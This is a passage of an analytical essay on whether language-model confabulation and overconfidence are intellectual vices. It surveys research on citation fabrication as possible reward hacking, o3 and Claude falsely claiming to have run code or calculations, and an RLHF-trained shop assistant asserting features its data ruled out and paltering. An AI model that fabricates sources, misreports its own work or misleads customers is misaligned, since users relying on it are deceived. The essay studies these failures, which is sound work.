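Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for more direct evidence. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi tested three open base models and three later versions of each, from successive stages of post-training. All twelve models answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine, with the prompt worded in four different ways.

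When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fake or misused citation rose from 34% to 74%. In the base models it fell from 9% to under 1%, but this doesn't show that they were honest, because they rarely cited anything. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The post-trained models' fabrication rate was 28 percentage points higher with the citation prompt than with this one.

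Naboulsi predicted that if post-training rewards fabrication, the increase would be steepest for questions about real but obscure works, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. Fabrication on those questions rose from about 5% before post-training to 57% after it, but it rose about as steeply on questions about famous works. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Fabrication could also have risen because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows a request for two citations will supply two even if it has to invent them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changed too.

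If reward does explain part of the guessing, this part is unlike a patient's confabulation. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student bluffing in an exam, and note that people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty. Nobody would call a student intellectually vicious for guessing on a multiple-choice test with no penalty for wrong answers, but people would object to a doctor who kept guessing when treating patients. Chatbots are mostly used in situations more like the doctor's, where people rely on the answers.

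### A check that fails on familiar names

Post-training also teaches models to decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another.

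The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of features pushes the model towards replying that it lacks the information. If the question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this default, and the model replies that he plays basketball. If it is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model replied quite consistently that he plays chess.

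The switch sometimes misfires even when the researchers do not intervene. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. For Karpathy, the features for familiar things were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to name a paper when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. The model had stored enough about Karpathy to recognise him but not enough to list his papers, and the switch responded to the recognition.

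This is the closest match to the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, whose check also lets through things it should stop. It looks like a competence failure, in that the model doesn't register what it doesn't know. One could argue that it is bad judgement in Crerar's sense, since the model treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer, a little as Dave treats eloquence as a sign that someone is worth hearing. But a handful of prompts to one small model can't show an entrenched habit.

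The evidence has other limits too. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The researchers often had to push the features much harder than normal to change an answer. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

The study does establish that post-training can discourage guessing as well as encourage it. When the researchers left out the assistant conversation format and had the model continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". The developers had trained the reluctance to guess into the assistant.

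### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate models that lack an answer from models that have it but still get the question wrong. They asked a model each trivia question six times, with three examples of good answers in the prompt. They counted the model as ignorant if it never gave the right answer and as having the knowledge if it was right all six times, and they left out the cases in between.

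Then they took the questions a model could answer and asked them again in less helpful prompts. One opened with three wrong answers to other questions. Another, full of typos, described a student who only needed to pass and should guess if unsure. The mildest asked for entirely factual answers.

The three models, which had seven to nine billion parameters and were small even then, got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong. The highest rates came from the prompts that opened with wrong answers. More surprisingly, the request for factual answers still produced errors on 4% to 12% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, and under this prompt it changed its answer to the Arctic fox. (The new prompts also had one example of a good answer, or none, in place of three, so the request for facts may not be to blame.)

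The distinction matters because the two kinds of error respond differently to the same fix. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence at the top of the prompt asking for precise answers regardless of issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the models could answer, depending on the model and prompt. It never corrected more than about 3% of the errors due to ignorance, because an instruction can't supply a fact the model lacks.

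In these cases the information was present, so a lack of knowledge can't excuse the errors. That doesn't make them vices, and most look like slips. On Sosa's analysis, we would expect even a competent thinker's ability to fail when a change in surroundings puts them in a bad situation, and a system built to continue text will tend to follow three wrong answers with a fourth.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to suspect something more general. The team looked for individual neurons (the small computing units in a network) whose activity predicts that a model is about to give a false answer. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six open models, measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself, and trained a simple classifier to use as few neurons as possible. Fewer than one in a thousand were enough.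 The classifier picked out false answers to trivia questions 70% to 84% of the time, against 56% to 68% for the same number of neurons chosen at random. In most cases it also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the selected neurons did worse than random ones on invented things.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt a false claim planted in the prompt, abandon a right answer when the user doubted it, and help with a dangerous request. The researchers conclude that confabulation is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so compromises truth or safety.

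If that is right, one disposition lies behind several failures, which is what a philosopher would want to see before calling something a trait. But tripling a neuron's activity puts a network in a state it would probably never reach by itself, and in some models compliance rose and then fell as the researchers increased the neurons' activity. The name "over-compliance" may also claim too much. The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, which had not yet been trained to assist users, so the disposition may be better described as a readiness to go along with whatever the text assumes than as an eagerness to please. Over-compliance also can't explain why the voice chatbot kept miscounting the letters in "seventeen", because an over-compliant model would have given in at the first correction. It is a further question whether a disposition found among neurons amounts to a character,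 and the "persona vectors" that researchers have found for traits such as sycophancy are also relevant to it.

### False reports of the model's own work

Models also make things up about themselves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, according to Anthropic, one path through the network estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But if a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without any such hints. Nothing ties the explanation to the process, so the model lacks the information it would need to give a true report. This is a competence failure that people share, as when cyclists confidently give a wrong explanation of how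 they keep their balance.

In another, less innocent example from Anthropic, Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out. It sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. They compared this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk that is indifferent to whether it is true, a comparison that needs separate examination.

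In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, often described actions it had not taken, such as running code on a laptop. When users questioned these claims, it tended to defend them. One possible cause Transluce raised is that o3 could no longer read its earlier reasoning when users asked about it. If so, the model had to answer questions about its past without any record of it, much as an amnesic patient does.

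Some such reports would make little sense as lies. One user found that o3 wrote as if it had spent a whole weekend reading some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The true figure would have impressed the user far more. A person doing the same job might truthfully have mentioned a weekend, so the model seems to have been filling in details from a human assistant's life.

Halstead and Westover think that at least some cases are worse than this. They asked o3-mini to carry out code by hand, exactly as written, because the correctness of the answer mattered. They argue that on difficult requests like this one, the model's written reasoning often reveals an intention to claim work it hasn't done. They trace the habit to how OpenAI trained these models to reason about its written policies, though they also suggest other explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them. If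 they are right, the cases they describe aren't confabulation, which by definition involves no intention to deceive. These cases would also be better candidates for vice than anything else in this section, since the written reasoning shows that the model had the information that the work hadn't been done.

### How often models guess when they could decline

Developers have reduced confabulation a good deal since the first chatbots, but it remains common on hard questions. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They report each model's score with no penalty for errors, which is its share of correct answers, and its score with a one-point penalty for each error. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers, and the model declined the remaining questions.

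| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The website Live in the Future gives newer figures from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all the questions right, so it answered about 37% wrongly and declined only a few. These figures are second-hand, and the developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are only a rough guide to the systems of late 2026. Both tests ask for obscure facts, so error rates in ordinary conversation should be lower.

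Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer questions right than GPT-5 and fewer wrong, because it declined to answer nearly five times as often. How often a model guesses evidently doesn't depend only on how much it has learned, so much of the difference in guessing presumably comes from choices developers made in post-training.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the models could have withheld their wrong answers. They had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline if they didn't. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who watches only accuracy would reject the method. In another test, the prompt stated how much credit the model would get for declining. All four models declined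 more often as the credit rose, but still not often enough. When the penalty for a mistake was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question, which is a sign of overconfidence and poor calibration.

These results separate habitual guessing from the other causes. A model that never encountered a fact, receives words in chunks, misreads a familiar name or can't observe its own arithmetic lacks something it needs to answer well, so its errors are competence failures. The slips that Simhi and colleagues provoked happen even though the model has the answer, but they come and go with the wording of the prompt, so they are weak evidence of any settled way of thinking. A model that guesses, however, can often detect that its answers are unstable, and it will decline more often if the prompt gives it reason to. The guessing also appears in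 every subject that researchers have tested, and it concerns how the model treats its own lack of evidence. It is therefore not simply a competence failure, although a habit that developers rewarded may reflect on them as much as on the model.

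## Whether confabulation shows indifference to truth

A model that guesses when it could decline behaves much like a person who doesn't care whether what they say is true. Philosophers have studied that kind of carelessness since Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986), and several now apply his analysis to language models. Some conclude that chatbots are always indifferent to truth, even when their answers are right. If so, confabulation would be a symptom of something close to a vice, unless indifference requires a mind capable of caring about truth.

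### Liars, bullshitters and slackers

In Frankfurt's account, a liar must have a view about what is true. A woman who lies about where she was last night, for example, builds her story to lead people away from where she believes she was. A bullshitter has some other aim, such as seeming clever or winning votes, and says whatever helps. He may never have considered whether it is true. In *Epistemic Insouciance*, Cassam (2018) quotes Frankfurt's verdict that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because the liar at least pays attention to the truth.

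The difference between lying and indifference to truth matters to listeners. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept for three hours, anyone who knows his habit learns that he slept for longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept, and says three hours because it sounds like a low number, his listeners learn nothing about how long he slept.

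Frankfurt also thinks that bullshitters hide what they are up to. A politician who tells every town that its people make it wonderful may not care whether this is true, or even whether the crowd believes it, but he wants the crowd to think he is sincere.

Cassam calls the attitude behind bullshit epistemic insouciance, a casual lack of concern about whether one's beliefs rest on fact or evidence. One of his examples is Boris Johnson, who made his name as a journalist with comic, untrue stories about the European Union and laughed it off when people debunked them. Cassam distinguishes insouciance from lying, which is an act rather than an attitude, and from deliberate hostility to knowledge. The tobacco companies that spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer showed this hostility, but they cared very much what the evidence showed, and many of their executives quit smoking when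 they saw it.

Cassam counts insouciance as a vice because it obstructs knowledge. People who don't care about evidence are less likely to find the truth, and a steady stream of half-truths can make other people doubt what they already know. A chatbot could cause such doubt whether or not it has any attitudes.

But Cassam does describe insouciance as an attitude that involves feeling. He decides that it requires only indifference to the facts, not contempt for them, since, as Battaly pointed out to him, a genuine slacker can't summon the energy for contempt. Yet he holds that "not even indifference is a pure absence", because being left cold by a question feels like something. A stone, which feels nothing, can't be indifferent in this sense.

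### Soft and hard bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's analysis to chatbots and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, a talk at the AAP conference, credits the paper with starting the recent debate. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a system normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. They argue that an invented citation comes from exactly the same process as a correct one.

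Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit is not. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect what its makers built it to do, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. True sentences may often be the most likely ones, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare this to good human bullshit, which usually contains some truth because truth is convincing.

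They recognize that the first half of the argument would also apply to a rock, which doesn't intend to convey truths but which no one would call a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions, and that its makers designed it to make those sentences convincing.

They are more cautious about hard bullshit. Their case for it rests on ChatGPT's function of imitating a person in conversation. If such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass itself off as something with beliefs and purposes, and so misleads people about what it is doing. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

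"ChatGPT is bullshit" groups Cassam's epistemic insouciance with hard bullshit, because both require the speaker to have a certain attitude or intention. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth. So even if the paper's argument that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit succeeds, it does not show that ChatGPT has the vice Cassam described.

### Can something that cannot care be indifferent?

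One objection to the argument is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it. Wyatt reports a version from the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan. A student who bluffs through a seminar doesn't care whether his remarks are true, but he could have cared. Whether a language model could care is highly contentious, so comparing it with the student assumes what needs proving.

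Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that by "indifference" they mean only a lack of concern. The philosopher Sarah Fisher accepts that sense but argues that the problem recurs elsewhere in their definition, which requires a bullshitter to say something. Saying something normally takes an intention to communicate, which is why stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't greet anyone. If a model has no mental states, it may not be a speaker.

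Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter puts some ulterior purpose ahead of the truth, and that without such a purpose, indifference to truth is nothing to condemn. An actor learning lines is indifferent to whether they are true, and he isn't bullshitting. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because an audience knows that an actor is acting, while people who ask a chatbot for a court case expect a real one. But their expectation doesn't give the chatbot a motive. If anyone has an ulterior purpose here, it is more plausibly the company that wants its product to seem knowledgeable.

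Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, a model predicts probable words, but the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge's longer treatment, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), develops this point into an account of what language models are for, and argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's, only partly answered the Frankfurtian argument.

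Accuracy of this kind doesn't refute Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who expect a bullshitter to be right fairly often. Stronger evidence against them would be that a model's answers change with the strength of its evidence, and to some extent they do. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested guessed far too much, but they declined more often when the prompt gave them reason to. A speaker who ignored the truth entirely would have no way of knowing which questions to decline.

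### Judging the process or the product

Fisher proposes a substitute notion of bullshit that needs no mental states, so the word can still be useful for machines. Mindless bullshitting, as she calls it, is giving an answer to a factual question when nothing has assessed the answer for truth. A model that simply predicts the next word does this, but one that looks the answer up does not, even if it relies on a poor source, just as a person who trusts a bad newspaper is mistaken without being a bullshitter. Writing a short story isn't mindless bullshitting either, because the user didn't ask for facts.

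Fisher's example comes from October 2023, when she asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It described a garden party in 1992, a misstep and a crowd of amused photographers. When she asked again a month later, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that it had begun to check its answers. The change could also have a simpler cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model, declines by default when nothing about a question looks familiar, without checking the claim itself, and ChatGPT may have started doing something similar.

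It is hard to say whether that default counts as an assessment for truth, though recognising a name is usually a fair sign of having some facts to offer. If it does, the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed to Karpathy came from a failed check, not from bullshitting. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" fits Fisher's definition much better, because the question was whether the case was real and the chatbot had no source to check.

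Wyatt goes further and starts with the answers themselves. He counts an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if it does nothing to advance the inquiry's aims. He adapts an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A tourist in Nice asks what a dish is, and the waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The tourist orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name bears some relation to the food, and an experienced diner might decode it, but it doesn't help the tourist.

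The advantage of this account is that it lets us call some chatbot answers bullshit and not others. Wyatt describes asking ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and getting five that didn't exist. He also describes asking Claude to review a draft and getting a report that found real flaws in his arguments. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both answers bullshit. Wyatt calls only the list bullshit, as most people would. Hicks and his coauthors might reply that a student who bluffs and happens to be right has still bluffed. Wyatt can allow for this because he defines bullshitting separately, as using a process that produces bullshit more often than not, and such a process will sometimes produce something useful.

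Whether a process is bullshit-conducive then depends largely on how one describes it. Answering obscure factual questions is not bullshit-conducive for GPT-5, which got slightly more of the SimpleQA questions right than wrong, but answering questions to which it has no answer surely is. Wyatt deals with this by making the label relative to a context. For example, a model trained only on medical articles but taught to answer every question is disposed to produce bullshit when asked what year Sally Hemings was born. He thinks language models are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense.

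An account like this can't establish insouciance, and Wyatt doesn't offer it for that purpose. Even a careful scholar fails to further her reader's inquiry when she misremembers a title. An obstructivist would start by judging outputs, which shows how much harm a system does, but the same harm can come from carelessness, ignorance or bad luck.

### Indifference in the reward

DeVilling locates the indifference in training, rather than in the model's mind or in any single answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a package will arrive. The chatbot could answer that it should come within three to five business days, or that it can't see the order. DeVilling argues that human raters tend to prefer the first answer because it sounds helpful, although the chatbot has no shipping data. Repeated over many comparisons, this preference teaches the model to sound as if it knows. DeVilling calls the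 result "the polite liar", a slightly misleading name, since the paper argues that nobody is lying. DeVilling also describes it as "bullshit without bullshitter", in which the reward measures whether people are satisfied and "truth carries no gradient", meaning that no adjustment in training pushes the model towards truth as such.

This is a good answer to the objection about caring, because it requires showing only that the reward could have included truth and didn't, not that the model could have cared about truth. But a reward that is indifferent to truth doesn't necessarily produce a system that is. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce and doesn't separately reward truth, yet it produced people, some of whom care a great deal about truth.

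The claim is also too strong as a description of all current training. Raters reject errors they notice, so ratings favour truth where raters can recognise it and answers that only appear true where they can't. Developers also use automatic rewards, such as those for code that passes its tests, which depend on correctness and not on how politely the model presents its answer. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan make a similar point against Hicks, Humphries and Slater, saying that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth.

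Unless a model earns more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly, these rewards favour true answers whether or not the model had any grounds for them. DeVilling cites research in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but less helpful in users' eyes, and presents this as the trade-off developers face.

OpenAI seems to have at least partly accepted the trade-off, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declines far more often than the older o4-mini. This doesn't show what the company rewarded, but it is hard to see how a model would decline so often if its training had punished or ignored every admission of ignorance. DeVilling's transcripts date from 2024. In one, a chatbot gives the exact time in Tokyo, then apologises for having no clock when the user objects. The diagnosis fits models trained mostly on ratings, and the habit it explains has weakened but not disappeared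 in some newer models.

### Measuring the gap between information and assertion

Whether a model asserts things without regard to its own information is partly an empirical matter. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a "Bullshit Index" to measure it. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and take the probability it gives to the answer as its "internal belief", p, a number between 0 and 1. Then they record what the model tells a user, y, which is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is

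BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two:

r(p, y) = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the two likely ones and denies the others, the average probability is 0.85 for the affirmed statements (μ₁) and 0.15 for the denied ones (μ₀), σ is about 0.35 and q is 0.5. The correlation is then about 0.99 and the index about 0.01. If it affirms the 0.9 and the 0.1 and denies the other two, both averages are 0.5 and the index is 1, the maximum. A model that denied the likely statements and affirmed the unlikely ones would also score about 0.01, because its claims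 would still depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues treat that as lying, which keeps the measure faithful to Frankfurt. A model that makes honest mistakes also scores low, since it claims what it rates as true.

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues used an imaginary shop in which an AI assistant can see product details and the customer sees only prices. The customer wants a certain feature, such as a high screen resolution. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information about the cheapest item listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. They compared small Llama models before and after training on human feedback that aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature.

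| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, 73% of the assistant's claims that an item had the feature came from cases where its information confirmed it. Afterwards the figure was 39%, barely better than the one in three that a customer could have assumed without asking, since the three situations were equally common. The assistant had become nearly as uninformative as Landes's friend who picks a number because it sounds low. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Yet when the researchers put the multiple-choice question to the trained model, its estimates had not worsened to the same degree. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

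This is stronger evidence of indifference to truth than a wrong birthday. When the product information doesn't mention the feature, a "yes" is ordinary confabulation, partly explained by ignorance. But when the information lists the feature as absent, the assistant has what it needs to answer correctly, and the training still made it say "yes" in two out of three cases.

It is still uncertain how much of this is indifference. The trained model said "yes" more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, so the truth still had some influence on its claims. The index also rises when a model starts saying "yes" at lower probabilities. If the model in the four-statement example affirmed everything except the statement it gave a probability of 0.1, its index would be about 0.35, although its estimates would still determine every claim. A speaker who affirms anything with at least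 a one-in-five chance of being true may be at fault, but is still taking probability into account.

The researchers also used another AI model as a judge to count different kinds of misleading talk. The biggest rise after training was in paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. The estimated harm to customers from paltering also nearly doubled. Liang and colleagues class paltering as bullshit, but it doesn't look like inattention to the truth, because a speaker usually has to know which truths to leave out. These counts are less reliable than the figures for plain claims, because human judges barely agreed with one another about what was bullshit, although the AI judge matched the majority of them 70% to 90% of the time.

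The experiment has two further limits as evidence of an attitude. First, the "internal belief" is itself an answer to a question, given in another format, so it shows that the information could affect the model's output, not that the model believed it. Second, the researchers trained small models to please customers in a shop, so the result shows what such training can do, but not how far it has shaped the chatbots people use.

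Liang and colleagues nonetheless treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They describe a model as having an "effective belief" and an "effective intent", meaning the outcome it in fact favours. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, whom they cite as opponents, hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that the relevant intent is the designers'. Liang and colleagues' measurements are compatible with both views.

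### An attitude or only a pattern

If insouciance were only a pattern of assertions that don't depend on the speaker's information, the trained shop assistant would nearly have it. Cassam gives this reading a little support. He allows that a slacker shows contempt for the facts by his conduct without feeling any, and he qualifies his claim that indifference has an affective side with the phrase "assuming that indifference has an affective quality".

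But the same pattern can occur in someone who isn't insouciant. A call-centre worker whose employer makes her read from a script may tell every customer that the product is excellent, whatever she knows about it. Her Bullshit Index would be high, but she may hate the job for this reason and check every claim she reads in the newspaper. The slacker is different because his not caring explains what he says. Insouciance therefore requires an attitude, and the pattern is only evidence of one.

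Insouciance might not have to be felt. It could be an ordering of priorities in which being right comes far below being liked or finishing the task quickly. A model could have that ordering without having feelings, if it has priorities of its own at all. Cassam describes insouciance as an attitude to inquiry as well, so researchers would have to look beyond what a model asserts. They could give it a search tool and see whether it uses the tool when its answers are unstable, and whether it stops doing so when no one will check. A model that was careless only where its training had rewarded carelessness would be more like the call-centre worker.

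On present evidence, most confabulation doesn't show indifference to truth. A model that lacks a fact, or mistakes a familiar name for a known answer, has failed to notice its ignorance, whereas an indifferent speaker could notice and doesn't care. Claude's claim to have calculated a cosine when it had apparently calculated nothing comes closer to Frankfurt's description of bullshit, because it misrepresents what the speaker has been doing. So does an assistant's report of a feature that its own information rules out. In these cases the model behaves as an insouciant speaker would, but it is unproven that it has the attitude.

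Habitual guessing could still be a vice of another kind. Cassam's definition also covers ways of thinking, and Goldman listed forming beliefs by guesswork among the bad ones. A person can guess too readily while caring a great deal about the answer. If a model's guessing is a vice, that is more likely because it is a bad way of thinking than because the model is indifferent to truth.

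## Overconfidence and the charge of arrogance

A guess does less harm when the speaker presents it as a guess. If ChatGPT had put the chance that *Varghese* was a real case at one in five, the lawyer who relied on it would have had a reason to check. Instead it presented the invented case as firmly as a real one. A speaker can be too sure for reasons unrelated to arrogance, a standard example of an intellectual vice, though listeners easily hear such firmness as arrogant.

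### Misjudgement, overstatement and self-importance

People would call a builder overconfident if he promised a new kitchen in two weeks and took five, but he could have done so for different reasons. He may have misjudged the work, which means his estimate was wrong. He may have overstated, privately thinking two weeks unlikely but promising it because customers like a firm date. In that case his estimate was sound, but he spoke with too much certainty. Or he may have been self-important, with such an inflated view of his own standing that he ignored the electrician who warned him about the wiring. Self-importance often leads to the other two, but a modest builder can misjudge a job, and a timid one can overstate because he is afraid of losing the customer.

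When a chatbot sounds too sure, that is evidence that it has misjudged or overstated something, but more evidence would be needed to show that it is self-important.

### Calibration and how researchers measure it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 90% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated if 180 were right. If only 140 are right, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

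Models state many different levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If the same model gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 60 right, the gap in that group would be zero, and the overall error would be (200/300) × 20 + (100/300) × 0, or about 13 points.

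The Brier score averages (p − y)² over individual answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the 140 right answers adds 0.01 to the total and each of the 60 wrong ones adds 0.81, which gives an average of 0.25. The model would have scored the same by saying 50% every time, and 0.21 by saying 70% every time.

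But a model that said 70% every time would not help users find the 60 wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can be badly calibrated and still rank well, like a teacher who marks every essay too generously but puts them in the right order.

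### Sound estimates in sentences that are too sure

A calibrated model can still mislead people. DeVilling imagines one that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", and users who trust those answers will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling suggests that it answer plainly only above 90% confidence, qualify its answer between 60% and 80%, and state its doubts first below 60%.

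*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes implicit from explicit confidence. Rats show implicit confidence by waiting longer for a food reward when they are surer of a decision. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, while its explicit confidence is the confidence it reports to the user. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 American medical questions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, typically claimed 90% to 100% confidence, and claimed more than 80% whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were more informative, since nearly all the probability was often on one option when a model was right but was frequently spread over several when it was wrong.

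These older models had information about their own uncertainty that didn't reach the user. This resembles the builder who promises two weeks against his better judgement, except that he considered his judgement and overrode it. The medical study doesn't show that a model takes its token probabilities into account when it states a percentage, and it may just write the sort of percentage that people write.

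### People and chatbots before and after a task

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of people and chatbots in five studies. Two were about predicting American football games and Oscar winners. In the other three, participants estimated their score before and after the main task. One of these was a drawing game with 20 sketches to identify, which 164 people played once and each chatbot played 30 times. Another was a quiz of 22 two-choice questions, which 110 people took and each chatbot took 100 times. The table gives the average scores and estimates.

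| Task and participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Drawings: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Drawings: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Quiz: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Quiz: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Quiz: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Quiz: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
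| Quiz: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised about one of twenty drawings and then estimated that it had recognised fourteen. Carnegie Mellon University's press release *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* says that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, but the results were more mixed. Haiku's estimates became more accurate after the quiz and in the last study, which asked about life at an unnamed university. Sonnet's became more accurate after the quiz but less accurate in the last study. People's estimates became less accurate after the quiz, ending below the score of 11 they could have expected from tossing a coin.

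Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance using cues from the experience itself, such as how hard it was to bring an answer to mind, and that chatbots lack these cues. If so, Gemini's estimate is a competence failure, since it had no way to detect how badly the game was going. But a complete lack of cues doesn't fit all the data. When ChatGPT-4 rated each of its guesses about drawings, its ratings distinguished right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's did (0.76 against 0.79). It had some information about which guesses were wrong, but its overall estimate of 16 out of 20 didn't reflect that information.

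### Harder problems and stronger models

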